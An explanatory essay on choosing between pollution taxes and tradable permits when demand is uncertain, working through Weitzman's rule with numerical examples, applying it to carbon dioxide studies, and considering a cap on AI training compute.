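# Tradable permits or taxes when demand is unknown: the theory, the record of emissions markets, and training compute

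## Taxes, permits and what the regulator does not know

A government that wants less of a harmful activity, without banning it outright, can put a price on the activity or ration it. The price is usually a tax on each unit, such as each tonne of sulphur dioxide that a power station emits. The most flexible kind of rationing uses tradable permits. The government fixes a total, issues that many permits and lets firms buy and sell them. Economists have compared the two methods since the 1960s, mostly with pollution in mind, and governments have tried both. By 2018 some 26 countries had a carbon tax or had scheduled one, and roughly 25 carbon trading programmes were running or in preparation, according to World Bank figures cited in Hsu's *Prices versus quantities*. The two methods lead to the same amount of the activity if the government knows exactly what it is worth to firms and what harm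 it does, but they can lead to different amounts if the government has to guess what it is worth.

Taxes and permits both respond to an external harm (or negative externality), which is damage that an activity does to people who have no say in it and get no compensation. The standard example is factory smoke, and it was already standard when Coase opened *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) with it. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, listed what smoke in a large town costs everyone except the factory owner: spoiled buildings and vegetables, extra laundry, extra house-cleaning and extra artificial light. None of this appears in the owner's accounts, so he keeps burning coal as long as another ton brings in more than it costs him. The last few tons earn him very little and may do his neighbours a lot of damage.

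A Pigouvian tax is a charge on each unit of an activity, equal to the harm that one more unit does to others (the marginal harm). Cars, for example, wear out the road, and without a toll or a fuel tax drivers pay nothing for the wear. If a mile of driving does two pence of damage and drivers are charged two pence a mile, they will keep making the trips that are worth the damage and drop the rest, without an official having to work out which trips those are. Pigou, whose book first appeared in 1920, argued that private contracts could not solve this problem, because the people harmed are not parties to the contract, but that the state could, by taxing harmful activities and subsidising helpful ones. He said the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads, applied this principle in "a very incomplete and partial manner".

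A tradable permit is a right to one unit of a capped activity, which its holder may use or sell, and the cap is the total number of permits for a period. Dales (1968), in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, proposed markets of this kind for water pollution. In the scheme, as Banzhaf (2020) describes it in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, a public board would create a fixed number of rights, each good for discharging one ton of waste, and the rights would have a price as long as polluters wanted more than existed. For example, a brewery and a cannery might each discharge ten tons a year into the same lake, and the board might give each of them five permits. The brewery can clean up a ton for $20, while the cannery needs $80. Without trade, each cleans up five tons, and the total cost is $500. With trade, the cannery buys the brewery's five permits at some price between $20 and $80, the brewery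 cleans up all ten of its tons, and the total cost falls to $200. The lake receives ten tons either way. A swimming club could also buy permits and leave them unused, and Dales expected conservation groups to do something similar. A tax of $50 a ton would lead to the same split, because cleaning up is cheaper than the tax for the brewery but not for the cannery.

Banzhaf thinks the division into two schools, with Pigou's heirs on one side and Dales on the other, is largely hindsight. Allen Kneese, the economist who did most to promote charges on pollution in the 1960s, barely cited Pigou, and a search of the JSTOR journal archive finds the phrase "Pigouvian tax" only twelve times in that decade. *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020) shows that Dales, an early advocate of permits, and the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who favoured taxes, all despaired of measuring the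 harm from pollution well enough to set a truly Pigouvian charge. They wanted politicians to choose a tolerable amount of pollution and economists to find the cheapest way to reach it.

### Demand, and the same curve read backwards

How firms react to a tax or a cap depends on what the activity is worth to them. Demand here means the most firms would pay for one more unit of the activity, on top of its existing costs, such as fuel, wages and equipment. It is also what they lose if they must do one unit less. Demand slopes downwards because firms that have to cut back give up their least valuable uses first.

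Most writers on pollution describe demand in terms of abatement. They start from the amount that firms would emit with no regulation and call the cost of cutting each further unit the marginal abatement cost. This is the demand curve read from right to left. If the sixtieth unit of some activity is worth $40 to firms, giving it up costs them $40. In a note to a diagram, Hsu describes the value to polluters of being allowed to emit as the mirror image of the abatement cost curve. Likewise, the "marginal benefit of abatement" is the marginal harm that society avoids. When an economist writes that abatement cost more than the regulator expected, this means that demand was higher than expected. The language of demand also suits activities that nobody would think of as waste to be cleaned up.

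### An example with full knowledge

Take an invented activity and let *x* be the number of units that firms use in a year. Demand, in dollars per unit, is

D(x) = 100 − x.

Without regulation, firms use 100 units, the point at which one more would be worth nothing to them. The marginal harm, H(x), is the damage in dollars that one more unit does to other people when firms use x units. Suppose that H(60) = 40. Since D(60) is also 40, the right amount is 60, provided that marginal harm does not fall as use grows. Below 60, firms would gain more from another unit than other people would lose, and above 60 they would gain less than other people would lose.

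A regulator who knows all this can set a tax *t* of $40, and firms will use the 60 units that are worth more than that to them. Or it can set a cap *Q* of 60 and let firms trade permits. If the permit price *p* started at $30, firms would want 70 permits but only 60 would exist, so buyers would bid the price up. At $50, firms would want only 50, and holders of the other ten would have to cut their price to sell. The price settles at $40. Under either policy, firms give up the same 40 units, which were worth between $0 and $40 each and $800 in total.

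The same equivalence holds for other numbers. W. David Montgomery proved this rigorously in 1972, and Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, states that for every tax there is a cap whose permits will trade at a price equal to that tax, and for every cap there is a tax that gives the same result. The two policies can differ in who ends up with the money. The tax raises 60 × $40 = $2,400, and so does an auction of the permits, but if the regulator gives the permits away, the $2,400 stays with whoever receives them.

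### Demand turns out higher

Now suppose the regulator has to fix its tax or its cap in advance, and each unit then turns out to be worth $10 more to firms than it had thought. Perhaps their product has come into fashion. Demand is now 110 − x. (More generally it is 100 + s − x, where *s* is the demand shock, a shift that firms can see and the regulator did not foresee. Here s = 10.)

With a tax of $40, firms expand until 110 − x = 40, at 70 units. With a cap of 60, they cannot expand that far, so they compete for the 60 permits and the permit price rises to $50.

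| | Demand as expected (s = 0) | Demand 10 higher (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 40 | 60 units, at $40 each | 70 units, at $40 each |
| Cap of 60 | 60 units, at $40 each | 60 units, at $50 each |

Suppose also that marginal harm rises with use, so that at 70 units it is somewhat above $40. The tax then allows too much use, because the last few units before 70 are worth barely more than $40 to firms and do more harm than that. The cap allows too little use, because at 60 units a firm would pay $50 for one more unit, which would do about $40 of harm. A regulator that had known about the shock would have aimed for somewhere between 60 and 70. If demand is instead $10 lower than expected, the tax cuts use to 50, which is too little, and the cap leaves it at 60, which is too much, with permits priced at $30.

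Only in extreme cases is the tax or the cap certain to be right. If every unit does exactly $40 of harm, however many there are, a $40 tax gives the right result whatever demand turns out to be. If the sixty-first unit would cause a catastrophe, a cap of sixty units does the same. Between these extremes, which error causes the greater loss depends on how steeply marginal harm rises compared with how steeply demand falls. Weitzman published a formula for this in 1974.

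A regulator that sees use at 70 can still correct its mistake by raising the tax. Dales called the tax approach a "trial-and-error procedure" and counted this as a reason to prefer permits, which hit the chosen total at the first attempt. Baumol and Oates agreed that the tax would need adjusting but saw little difficulty in doing so. As Berta quotes them, if the first rates did not cut pollution enough, "one would simply raise the tax rates".

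Dales's objection holds only if 60 was the right total to insist on, and after a surprise in demand it usually isn't. A cap needs revising too, and a permit price of $50 where the regulator expected $40 is just as good a sign that demand has moved. So the comparison between taxes and caps concerns the period between revisions, when firms already know the new demand and the rule still rests on the old guess. Weitzman has in mind a cycle of perhaps five to ten years. If regulators could revise taxes and caps every week at no cost, the choice between them would matter little.

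### Training compute

Economists developed most of this theory for smoke, sewage and carbon dioxide. A more recent candidate for a tax or a cap is the computing power that goes into artificial intelligence. Before anyone can use an AI model, its developer has to train it by running it over very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP here is a count of operations, not the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second.

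Some people want to limit training compute because they fear what very capable models might do, by accident or in the wrong hands, or because they think the field is moving too fast to be safe. Limiting compute could address both worries. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the general performance of models improves predictably with more compute. Compute is also easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. A large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making those chips. A regulator can also count compute, which both a tax and a permit require. Sastry and colleagues include physical "compute caps" and changes to the overall pace of AI progress among the policies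 they explore, though they disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

Firms' demand for training compute seems hard to know, for reasons that have no close parallel in a power station's demand for coal. A developer commits to a training run before it knows what the model will be able to do or what customers will pay for it. Better algorithms also change what a FLOP is worth. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, a 2017 neural network design that made much more efficient use of compute and data in producing capable models. An advance like that could raise demand for compute, because each FLOP achieves more, or lower it, because a firm needs fewer FLOPs for the same result, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect will be larger. Developers may have better estimates of their demand than a regulator does, but they have little reason to share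 them if the regulator will use them to set their tax.

Whether the activity is smoke or compute, a regulator in this position has roughly four options:

- A tax on each unit. Firms know the price in advance, and the regulator finds out afterwards how much they used.
- A cap with trade. The regulator knows the total in advance, and firms find out afterwards what a unit costs.
- A mixture of the two, such as a cap with a ceiling on the permit price. If the regulator in the example had offered extra permits at $45 to anyone who asked, the surprise in demand would have taken use to 65 units and the price to $45.
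- Neither. The regulator can write rules for each firm or each type of plant, which is how the United States mostly dealt with air and water pollution in the 1960s and early 1970s. It might also conclude that the harm depends so much on who carries out the activity, and how, that the number of units is the wrong thing to control.

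## Comparing a tax and a cap when demand is uncertain

The usual way to compare a tax with a cap under uncertainty comes from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which calculates society's average loss under each when the regulator has misjudged firms. The result is a single line of algebra. Other economists soon reached much the same result independently, including Adar and Griffin, whose *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (1976) derived it specifically for pollution.

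### From costs and benefits to demand and harm

Weitzman's article is about any large organisation, from a company to a whole economy, in which the producers of a good know more about making it than the centre does. The centre wants them to produce the right amount. Producing an amount *q* costs C(q) and brings benefits B(q). The centre can set a price and let the producers choose the most profitable amount, or it can order an amount directly.

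To fit pollution into this scheme, Weitzman treats clean air as the good, so his marginal cost curve is the demand curve read backwards and his marginal benefit curve is marginal harm. He makes a similar translation in a footnote on distributing scarce petrol, where the cost function is the negative of a user's gain, measured by the area under their demand curve.

The regulator still moves first, but it now knows average demand and has some idea of how far demand might differ from the average. Once firms have responded to the shock, the tax and the cap are both wrong, except by chance. Weitzman asked which comes closer to the best outcome.

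A rule that adjusted to the demand shock would do better than either a fixed tax or a fixed cap. Weitzman set such rules aside because a contract that covers every eventuality is expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and often only the firm knows which one has occurred. He compared one price with one quantity because both are simple and familiar, and he admitted he had no deeper reason for limiting the comparison to them.

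### Two triangles

Let demand fall by *c* dollars with each extra unit and let marginal harm rise by *b* dollars. If the regulator plans for 60 units at $40, the two lines are

D(x) = 40 + s − c(x − 60)

H(x) = 40 + b(x − 60).

With c = 1, the first line is again 100 + *s* − x. The shock *s* is zero on average, and its variance, σ², is the average of *s*². The regulator cannot see *s*, so it sets a tax of $40 or a cap of 60. Weitzman shows that when the lines are straight, the best tax and cap are the ones that would be right for average demand.

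Suppose now that s is positive. The right amount of use is where the new demand line crosses marginal harm:

x* = 60 + s/(b + c).

The cap keeps use at 60, so firms go without the units between 60 and x*, each of which was worth more to them than the harm it would have done. The first of these units was worth s dollars more than its harm, and the gap shrinks to nothing at x*. The loss is a triangle with height s and base s/(b + c):

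Loss under the cap = s² / 2(b + c).

The tax has the opposite effect. Firms expand until the last unit is worth $40 to them, at 60 + s/c, which is beyond x*. The last unit does 40 + bs/c dollars of harm, so the gap there is bs/c. The base of this second triangle is the distance from x* to 60 + s/c, which works out as bs/c(b + c). Half of height times base gives

Loss under the tax = b²s² / 2c²(b + c).

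A negative shock produces the same two triangles on the other side of 60. The loss under the tax is always (b/c)² times the loss under the cap. Subtracting the first from the second and averaging over the possible shocks gives the advantage of the tax:

**Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c².**

If Δ is positive, the tax does better on average. This happens when b is smaller than c, meaning that marginal harm is flatter than demand. If marginal harm is steeper, the cap does better, and if the slopes are equal, the two do equally well. This is the Weitzman rule. In Weitzman's notation, c is C″ and b is −B″. Adar and Griffin's version has the opposite sign because they subtracted in the other order.

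### The same shock with gentle and with steep harm

In this example, c = 1 and demand is either $10 higher or $10 lower than expected, with equal probability, so σ² = 100. The table shows the results for a gentle and a steep harm slope when demand is $10 higher.

| | Gentle harm (b = 0.25) | Steep harm (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right amount of use | 68 | 62 |
| Use under the cap | 60 | 60 |
| Loss under the cap | ½ × 10 × 8 = $40 | ½ × 10 × 2 = $10 |
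| Use under the tax | 70 | 70 |
| Loss under the tax | ½ × 2.50 × 2 = $2.50 | ½ × 40 × 8 = $160 |
| Advantage of the tax | $37.50 | −$150 |

When demand is $10 lower, the right amount is 52 with gentle harm and 58 with steep harm. The tax reduces use to 50 and the cap leaves it at 60. The losses are the same as before, so the bottom row also gives the average, Δ.

When the damage from each extra unit rises slowly, one more unit does $37.50 of damage at 50 units and $42.50 at 70. A charge of $40 is nearly right anywhere in that range, so the regulator can let firms choose the amount. When the damage rises steeply, one more unit does no damage at 50 units and $80 of damage at 70. The regulator then knows the right amount to within two units but has only a vague idea of the right price.

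### What the terms of the formula mean

The formula also splits into a gain and a loss:

Δ = σ²/2c − bσ²/2c².

The first term is what firms gain from being free to adjust their use. Under the tax, they use ten extra units in a good year, worth between $40 and $50 each and $450 in total. In a bad year they give up ten units worth between $30 and $40 each, or $350 in total. Their average use is still 60, but they have shifted ten units from years when those units are worth less to years when they are worth more. This leaves firms $50 a year better off on average than a constant 60 would.

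The second term is the harm that these swings do to everyone else. If marginal harm rises steeply, the ten extra units in a good year do $600 of damage, while the ten units that firms give up in a bad year would have done only $200. On average the swings add $200 of harm a year, far more than the firms' gain of $50. If marginal harm rises gently, the two figures are $412.50 and $387.50, so the swings add only $12.50 a year, which leaves the tax $37.50 better than the cap.

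More uncertainty makes both terms larger in the same proportion. If the shocks are ±$20 instead of ±$10, every triangle is twice as high and twice as wide, so all the losses quadruple and Δ becomes $150 in one case and −$600 in the other. Adar and Griffin note that the gap between the two policies is proportional to the variance, but the choice between them does not depend on it. A regulator can therefore apply the rule without knowing how wrong its demand forecast might be. It needs the variance only to judge how much the choice matters.

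The slope of demand, c, has a less simple effect because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A demand shock of $10 moves use under the tax by 10/c units. If demand is very flat, with c = 0.2, use moves by 50 units, and the cap does better by $62.50 even though marginal harm rises slowly (b = 0.25). If demand is very steep, with c = 10, use moves by only one unit under the tax and not at all under the cap, and the tax does better by less than $5. With these shocks and this value of b, the tax's advantage can never exceed $50, whatever the slope of demand, while the cap's advantage grows without limit as demand flattens.

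### Mistakes about the harm

The formula includes the variance of demand but not uncertainty about how much harm the activity does. This seems odd, since harm is often what the regulator knows least about.

A mistake about harm gives no reason to prefer one policy over the other, because firms do not consider the harm when they decide how much to use. Suppose demand turns out as expected but every unit does $10 more damage than the regulator believed. Firms use 60 units under either the tax or the cap. If the harm from each extra unit rises slowly, the right amount would have been 52, and the loss is $40 under both policies.

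This remains true when the regulator is wrong about demand as well, as long as the two mistakes are unrelated. Under the tax, the unexpected $10 of harm falls on 70 units in some years and on 50 in others, and under the cap it falls on 60 every year, so the average is the same. (If harm tends to be high just when demand is high, the averages differ and the cap gains.)

The regulator still needs to know something about harm, because b describes harm. It can choose correctly even if it is badly wrong about the level, but a large error in the average slope may lead it to choose the wrong policy.

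### One firm or many

Demand here means the total demand of all firms, and s is a shock to that total. Shocks that cancel out between firms do not affect the comparison. If a brewery is busy and a cannery is slack, the brewery buys permits from the cannery under a cap, or uses more while the cannery uses less under a tax, and total use stays the same in both cases.

Δ is the right formula for a cap with trade, but it makes the tax look worse than it is when applied to limits that firms cannot trade. Most of Weitzman's discussion of many producers gives each of them a fixed quota. The tax then has a further advantage because it moves production to whoever turns out to be cheapest, while quotas keep it where the regulator first put it. This advantage is larger when there are more producers and their costs are less closely related. In a footnote, Weitzman adds that Dales's market in pollution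 rights would remove it, because trading merges all the cost curves into one.

### What Weitzman claimed

Weitzman did not write the article as an argument for taxes, though readers sometimes take it as one because later economists used its rule to argue for carbon taxes. He began by complaining that the average Western economist had "at least a vague preference toward indirect control by prices" and that economic theory gave little support for it. He rejected the claim that setting a price takes less information than setting a quantity, since the central planner has to know exactly the same things to get either right. He was also unimpressed by the argument that prices lead to production at the lowest cost, because low costs are of little use if the total produced is wrong. If a rescue operation needed a certain number of flights, ordering each airline to supply some aircraft would be wasteful,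 but naming a price per flight and waiting to see how many were offered would be much worse.

He also pointed out that companies rarely allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting their divisions maximise profits, though they are free to. Ford and General Motors tried this on a small scale and went back to ordinary planning.

Weitzman did not think Δ could settle a real decision alone. Law, politics and enforcement matter too, and sometimes a practical detail decides the question. An inspector cannot easily measure how much waste seeps out of an open-pit mine but can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment, so a tax on seepage is a poor idea whatever the slopes. He offered Δ as a benchmark for weighing such considerations. In the gentle case above, a regulator should still choose the cap if it costs over $37.50 a year less to run than the tax.

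Weitzman thought that "prices can be a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can", because the loss under a tax can be enormous when demand is flat or harm is steep, while the loss from wrongly choosing a cap is usually more moderate. He expected planners who were unsure of the slopes to prefer a cap as the more conservative option.

### Assumptions

The derivation treats both curves as straight lines near the planned amount. Weitzman justified this by assuming the uncertainty is small, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The approximation is less reliable when demand might double.

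The shock also has to raise or lower demand by the same number of dollars at every level of use. Adar and Griffin tried a shock that multiplies the cost of cutting pollution by some factor, so that the most expensive cuts are also the least predictable. They thought this was realistic because the technology for the hardest cuts is the least proven. The choice then depends on the probabilities of different shocks as well as on the slopes. They advised trying several distributions to see whether the answer changes.

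The model assumes that no firm is large enough to affect the tax or the permit price, and that each firm knows its own demand when it acts. Adar and Griffin show that cautious firms that are unsure of their own costs will cut less under a tax than the average cost would justify, so a tax meant to limit use to 60 units leaves it higher. The model also covers one period at a time, with no revision during the period and with harm that depends on that period's use. Harm from a stock that builds up over decades needs a separate calculation that uses the same two slopes.

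In 2018, Weitzman judged that the original insight had largely survived later work on nonlinear curves, correlated shocks and investment. It holds that, other things being equal, a flatter marginal harm curve or a steeper demand curve favours the tax.

A more awkward assumption is that the regulator knows the slope of demand. Weitzman dealt with this briefly in a footnote. If the regulator is unsure how strongly firms respond to a price, and this uncertainty is unrelated to the shock, the second term of the formula grows by a factor of 1 + δ², where δ is the standard deviation of the response divided by its average. This always strengthens the case for the cap, but the uncertainty may have to be large to change the decision. In the gentle case, δ² would have to exceed 3, which means a standard deviation more than 1.7 times the average.

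In *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, Hill (2024) goes further and does not assume that the regulator has a single set of probabilities for firms' costs. He ranks policies by their worst case over all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the evidence only puts upper and lower limits on the marginal cost of cutting emissions, the best cap never does worse than the best tax. It does strictly better if all anyone knows about the slope of that cost is that it is positive, as Hill thinks is true of carbon dioxide. His condition uses the lowest slope that the regulator cannot rule out, whereas Weitzman's formula uses a known slope. This fits Weitzman's remark about flat demand, since a regulator who cannot rule out a flat stretch has to allow for use far beyond the plan.

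However, the worst case can mislead about how large the cap's advantage is. The advantage Hill can guarantee for the cap shrinks as marginal harm gets flatter, so his result may favour the cap by very little where Weitzman's rule most strongly favours the tax. When the evidence supports some probabilities, Hill's formula contains both a version of Weitzman's comparison and a term for the uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The choice between the tax and the cap then depends on which is larger.

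Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming a different gap in the regulator's knowledge. His regulator knows the average harm per unit and the probabilities of different costs, but not how harm and cost are related. It can choose any schedule of charges, including one that rises with use. Marginal harm is constant in this model, so a simple tax would be optimal under Weitzman's assumptions. But in the worst case the activity does all its damage when demand is high and firms cut back least, and only a fixed quantity protects against this. Kang stresses that the result applies only to guarding against the worst case when information is scarce. If the regulator has good reason to think that harm tends to be low when demand is high, a fixed price per unit is again best, even under his worst-case criterion.

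Hill and Kang find that Weitzman's formula still holds for a regulator who is willing to judge policies by their average outcomes. But they also show that part of the case for a tax depends on judging policies this way, and a regulator who fears one terrible outcome more than a long run of small losses may reasonably decline to do so.

### Irreversible investment

Firms in the basic model can change their use freely once they see the shock. In practice, cutting back often requires equipment that has little resale value. A power station can cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by buying low-sulphur coal, which it can stop doing the next year, or by building a scrubber, a permanent investment that removes the sulphur from its exhaust gas.

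A tax and a cap expose a plant owner who is considering a scrubber to different risks, which should matter for the choice of policy. Under a steady tax the scrubber saves a known amount each year, while under a cap the saving depends on the permit price. If that price collapses after the owner has bought the scrubber, the money is wasted, so the owner may do better to delay the purchase until the price is clearer.

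Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, modelled how much irreversible investment affects the comparison between a tax and a cap. Half of the firms in their model can vary their emissions freely, and the other half can cut them only by investing irreversibly. They found that irreversibility favours the tax, but only slightly. In the simple two-period version, the tax does better when the harm slope is below 1 + 0.5r/(1 + 2r), where *r* is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this threshold is about 1.02, compared with 1 when firms can undo their investments.

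They then let the number of firms drift up and down at random over many years and solved a version of the model by computer. Firms' behaviour changed a lot. Once the investing firms had cut their emissions by 40 per cent, the permit price had to be almost three times the annual cost of further equipment before they would buy any more. Permit prices were more volatile and could at times fall to zero. Yet the average total cost to society hardly changed, and neither did the choice between tax and cap, because firms had too little equipment in the early years and too much later, and the two roughly cancelled out. The regulator could offset part of the remaining cost by issuing slightly more permits.

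Baldursson and von der Fehr assumed that investments were completely irreversible and that the number of firms was unusually variable. Both assumptions should exaggerate the effect, and when they halved the variability, the effect practically vanished. They warn that the result comes from one rather specific model. In that model the tax and the cap stay fixed forever, so firms face no risk that a later government will abolish either.

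That model also assumes that no firm misreads the market. Aldy and Armitage (2022), in *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty*, think that real firms routinely do. A firm that faces a tax can compare it with its own costs and act. Under a cap, a firm often has to decide how much to cut before it knows the permit price, which depends on rivals' costs that it cannot see. If firms guess differently, some cut too much and others too little, and the cap is no longer met at the lowest cost. California's market in low-carbon fuel credits gives some idea of how much firms can disagree. On days with more than one reported trade, the highest and lowest prices differed by about 20 per cent on average.

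Suppose that in the example with 60 permits, half the market guesses the permit price $5 too high and the other half guesses it $5 too low. If the two halves have identical demand, the first uses 2.5 units too few and the second 2.5 too many. Total use is still 60, but society loses $12.50. When marginal harm rises gently, this loss increases the advantage of the tax from $37.50 to $50. When marginal harm rises steeply, it only reduces the advantage of the cap from $150 to $137.50.

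## The case for a tax

The main argument for taxing carbon dioxide applies the Weitzman rule, under which a tax does better when marginal harm is flatter than demand. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air over decades, and in the late 1990s several economists worked out that this makes marginal harm almost flat over the few years between policy revisions. A tax also has practical advantages that do not depend on these slopes. Its best-known weakness is that nobody can say in advance how much firms will emit.

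### Harm that builds up

Carbon dioxide warms the planet for generations, so the damage in any year depends on the accumulated stock, unlike the damage from smoke particles, which comes soon after they are emitted. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) gives rough figures. In 1995 the atmosphere held about 760 billion tonnes of carbon, 170 billion more than before industrialisation, and the world was adding around 10 billion a year. Stopping all emissions for a year would have changed the excess by 6 per cent at most, and in practice by less, because the oceans quickly absorb a quarter to a half of what people emit.

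In Pizer's stylised diagram, marginal harm rises from about $1 for the first tonne above the pre-industrial level to just over $20 at the 1995 stock. A year's emissions raise it by little more than $1, so a tax set at the marginal harm will be about right whether firms emit a lot that year or a little. The argument holds even if climate damage is large or poorly understood, because a mistake about its level makes a tax and a cap worse by the same amount.

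Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, put this into Weitzman's formula. Let *b* now be the amount by which a year's marginal harm rises with each extra tonne in the stock, and let *c* still be the slope of demand. The advantage of the tax becomes

**Δ = σ²(c − bPK) / 2c².**

*P* adds up the effect of a tonne over all the years it stays in the air:

P = (1 + r) / [(1 + r) − (1 − d)²(1 + g)],

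where *r* is the interest rate, *d* is the share of the stock that decays each year and *g* is the yearly growth of b. *K* is 1 if demand shocks in different years are unrelated. It is larger if one year of high demand tends to follow another, because the extra emissions then pile up. For a pollutant that disappears within the year, P and K are both 1 and the formula is Weitzman's again.

For carbon dioxide, Newell and Pizer use an interest rate of 5 per cent, decay of 0.83 per cent a year and damage growth of 2.5 per cent, which makes P about 25. This correction favours the cap, but it is far too small to close the gap between the slopes. On their figures, demand falls by $16 a tonne for each extra 100 million tonnes emitted in a year, while marginal harm, even counting all later years, rises by about a fifth of a cent. A typical demand shock of $13 a tonne moves emissions under the tax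 by some 80 million tonnes. Letting firms adjust is worth about $520 million in the first year, while the swings add roughly $70,000 of climate damage.

| Years the policy stays fixed | Extra gain from the tax, $ billion | Extra gain as a multiple of the cap's own gain | How many times steeper harm must be for the cap to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 7,300 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2,000 |
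| 10 | 11 | 3.8 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 21 | 2.7 | 680 |
| 40 | 35 | 1.2 | 360 |

The last column shrinks because demand shocks persist from year to year, damage grows with the economy and cutting emissions gets cheaper. Newell and Pizer expect these trends to make a cap the better choice eventually. Their model also leaves out a possible effect of lasting shocks. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, find that such shocks shift the harm curve along with the cost curve, and that these shifts affect the choice as much as the slopes do. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, likewise accept that the harm curve is very flat but deny that a tax must therefore be the better choice.

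Newell and Pizer argue that harm steep enough to justify a cap would also justify drastic cuts, which is their answer to anyone who rejects the estimate of b because they think climate damage is far worse than these figures imply. On their central figures and a 20-year horizon, a cap is better only if the right policy is to end emissions almost at once. They then tried 29,196 combinations of interest rates, growth rates and other parameters. The tax did better whenever the best first-year cut was below about 40 per cent, unless the existing stock was less than 20 times a year's emissions or the slopes of harm and cost were diverging by more than 10 per cent a year. The limits set by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent in forecast world emissions. In their model, no set of beliefs about the climate makes both a cut of that size and the use of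 a cap optimal. But a government might choose a small cut because voters will accept no more, in which case the size of the cut does not show how harmful it believes emissions to be.

### How long a mistake lasts

*Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant* (Hoel and Karp, 2001) independently reached similar conclusions and also examined the effect of the time between policy revisions. Suppose demand is $10 higher than expected until the next revision, so firms emit more under a tax. If the revision comes after two years instead of one, firms benefit from the extra emissions for twice as long, so their gain doubles. But twice as much extra pollution accumulates, and since the loss from a deviation grows with its square, the loss quadruples. Frequent revision therefore favours the tax, although the difference between the two policies approaches zero as the time between revisions gets very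 short.

Their results take the form of a critical value for b/c, above which the cap is better. The ratio has units, so comparing it with 1, as in Weitzman's case, would be meaningless. These are the critical values at an interest rate of 3 per cent and a decay rate of 0.5 per cent:

| Length of each period | Whole path of taxes fixed at the start | Tax reset each period to suit the current stock |
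|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.040 | 0.535 |
| 10 years | 0.0044 | 0.0090 |
| 25 years | 0.0021 | 0.0028 |

Hoel and Karp estimate the ratio for carbon dioxide at 0.000014 and 0.00002. With ten-year periods, the tax would still be better even if the true ratio were 100 times the larger estimate. Where they had a choice, Hoel and Karp picked parameters that favour the cap, but they also assumed that a shock in one period reveals nothing about the next, which favours the tax. The model is less reliable for long periods because it ignores decay and discounting within each one. When the shock multiplies the cost of cutting emissions instead of adding to it, the choice also depends on the size of the existing stock, and the algebra no longer gives a simple rule.

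### Simulations, including a catastrophe

Pizer tested the same idea in a 1997 paper, using a larger model that he adapted from the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. He treated economic growth, the cost of cutting emissions, the sensitivity of the climate and the damage from warming as uncertain and ran thousands of random trials. The best tax started at $7 a tonne of carbon in 2010 and the best cap at 13 billion tonnes, and both rose over time. Compared with no policy, the tax left the world $337 billion better off and the cap $69 billion.

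A calculation for 2010 alone helps to explain the gap. The best tax gained $2.5 billion and the best cap $0.3 billion. The best cap was so loose that in about half the trials firms would have emitted less than it allowed anyway. A tighter cap was risky because nobody knew how fast the economy would grow. Holding emissions to their 1990 level might have cost anything from nothing to $180 for the last tonne. On average this cap did over $10 billion more harm than good, whereas any tax up to about $20 did more good than harm. Weitzman's formula, with slopes from the same model, also favoured the tax but put its advantage at $10 billion, over four times the simulated figure.

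All of this assumes that damage rises smoothly. If the ice sheets or ocean currents have a breaking point, marginal harm could rise very steeply there. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) tests this by making damage depend on warming, divided by three degrees Celsius, raised to some power. With a power of 2, damage is gradual, and the tax gains $138 billion against the cap's $20 billion. With a power of 12, warming does almost no damage below three degrees and destroys the economy above four. The cap then gains over $600 billion more than the tax, but both gain over $34 trillion, so the difference is less than 2 per cent. The cap overtakes the tax at a power of about 6, where six degrees of warming would cost nearly half of world output, and it does no more than 10 per cent better in any of the cases.

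The cap's advantage stays small partly because the warming caused by a given amount of emissions is uncertain. In the model, 50 to 78 per cent of emissions stay in the air, and doubling the concentration warms the planet by anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 degrees. A cap on emissions therefore cannot guarantee that warming stays below three degrees, so a cautious regulator has to cut more than will usually prove necessary, just as it would with a tax. The breaking point is also unknown, and if it could lie anywhere over a wide range, average damage again rises smoothly and the case for the cap weakens.

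Pizer prefers percentages because he doesn't trust the absolute dollar amounts from such models, but percentages also make the tax look better. In dollars, the cap's advantage in the catastrophic case is about five times the tax's advantage of $118 billion in the gradual case. He also assumed that emissions drop to a low level at no cost after 2060, so the policy has to control them for only 50 years.

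Murray, Newell and Pizer criticise several comparisons of this kind for not properly allowing firms to save permits for later years (banking) or use permits from future years early (borrowing). This flexibility makes a cap less rigid, but in Weitzman's 2018 model, whenever a cap with banking and borrowing does better than a fixed cap, a fixed tax does better than both. He finds this even though he assumes that firms know their costs for two periods ahead and can plan their saving perfectly.

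### Practical advantages

Under a tax, investors know what each unit will cost, so they do not have to forecast permit prices, which Aldy and Armitage think firms do badly. But that certainty lasts only as long as the law does, and a new government can repeal a tax.

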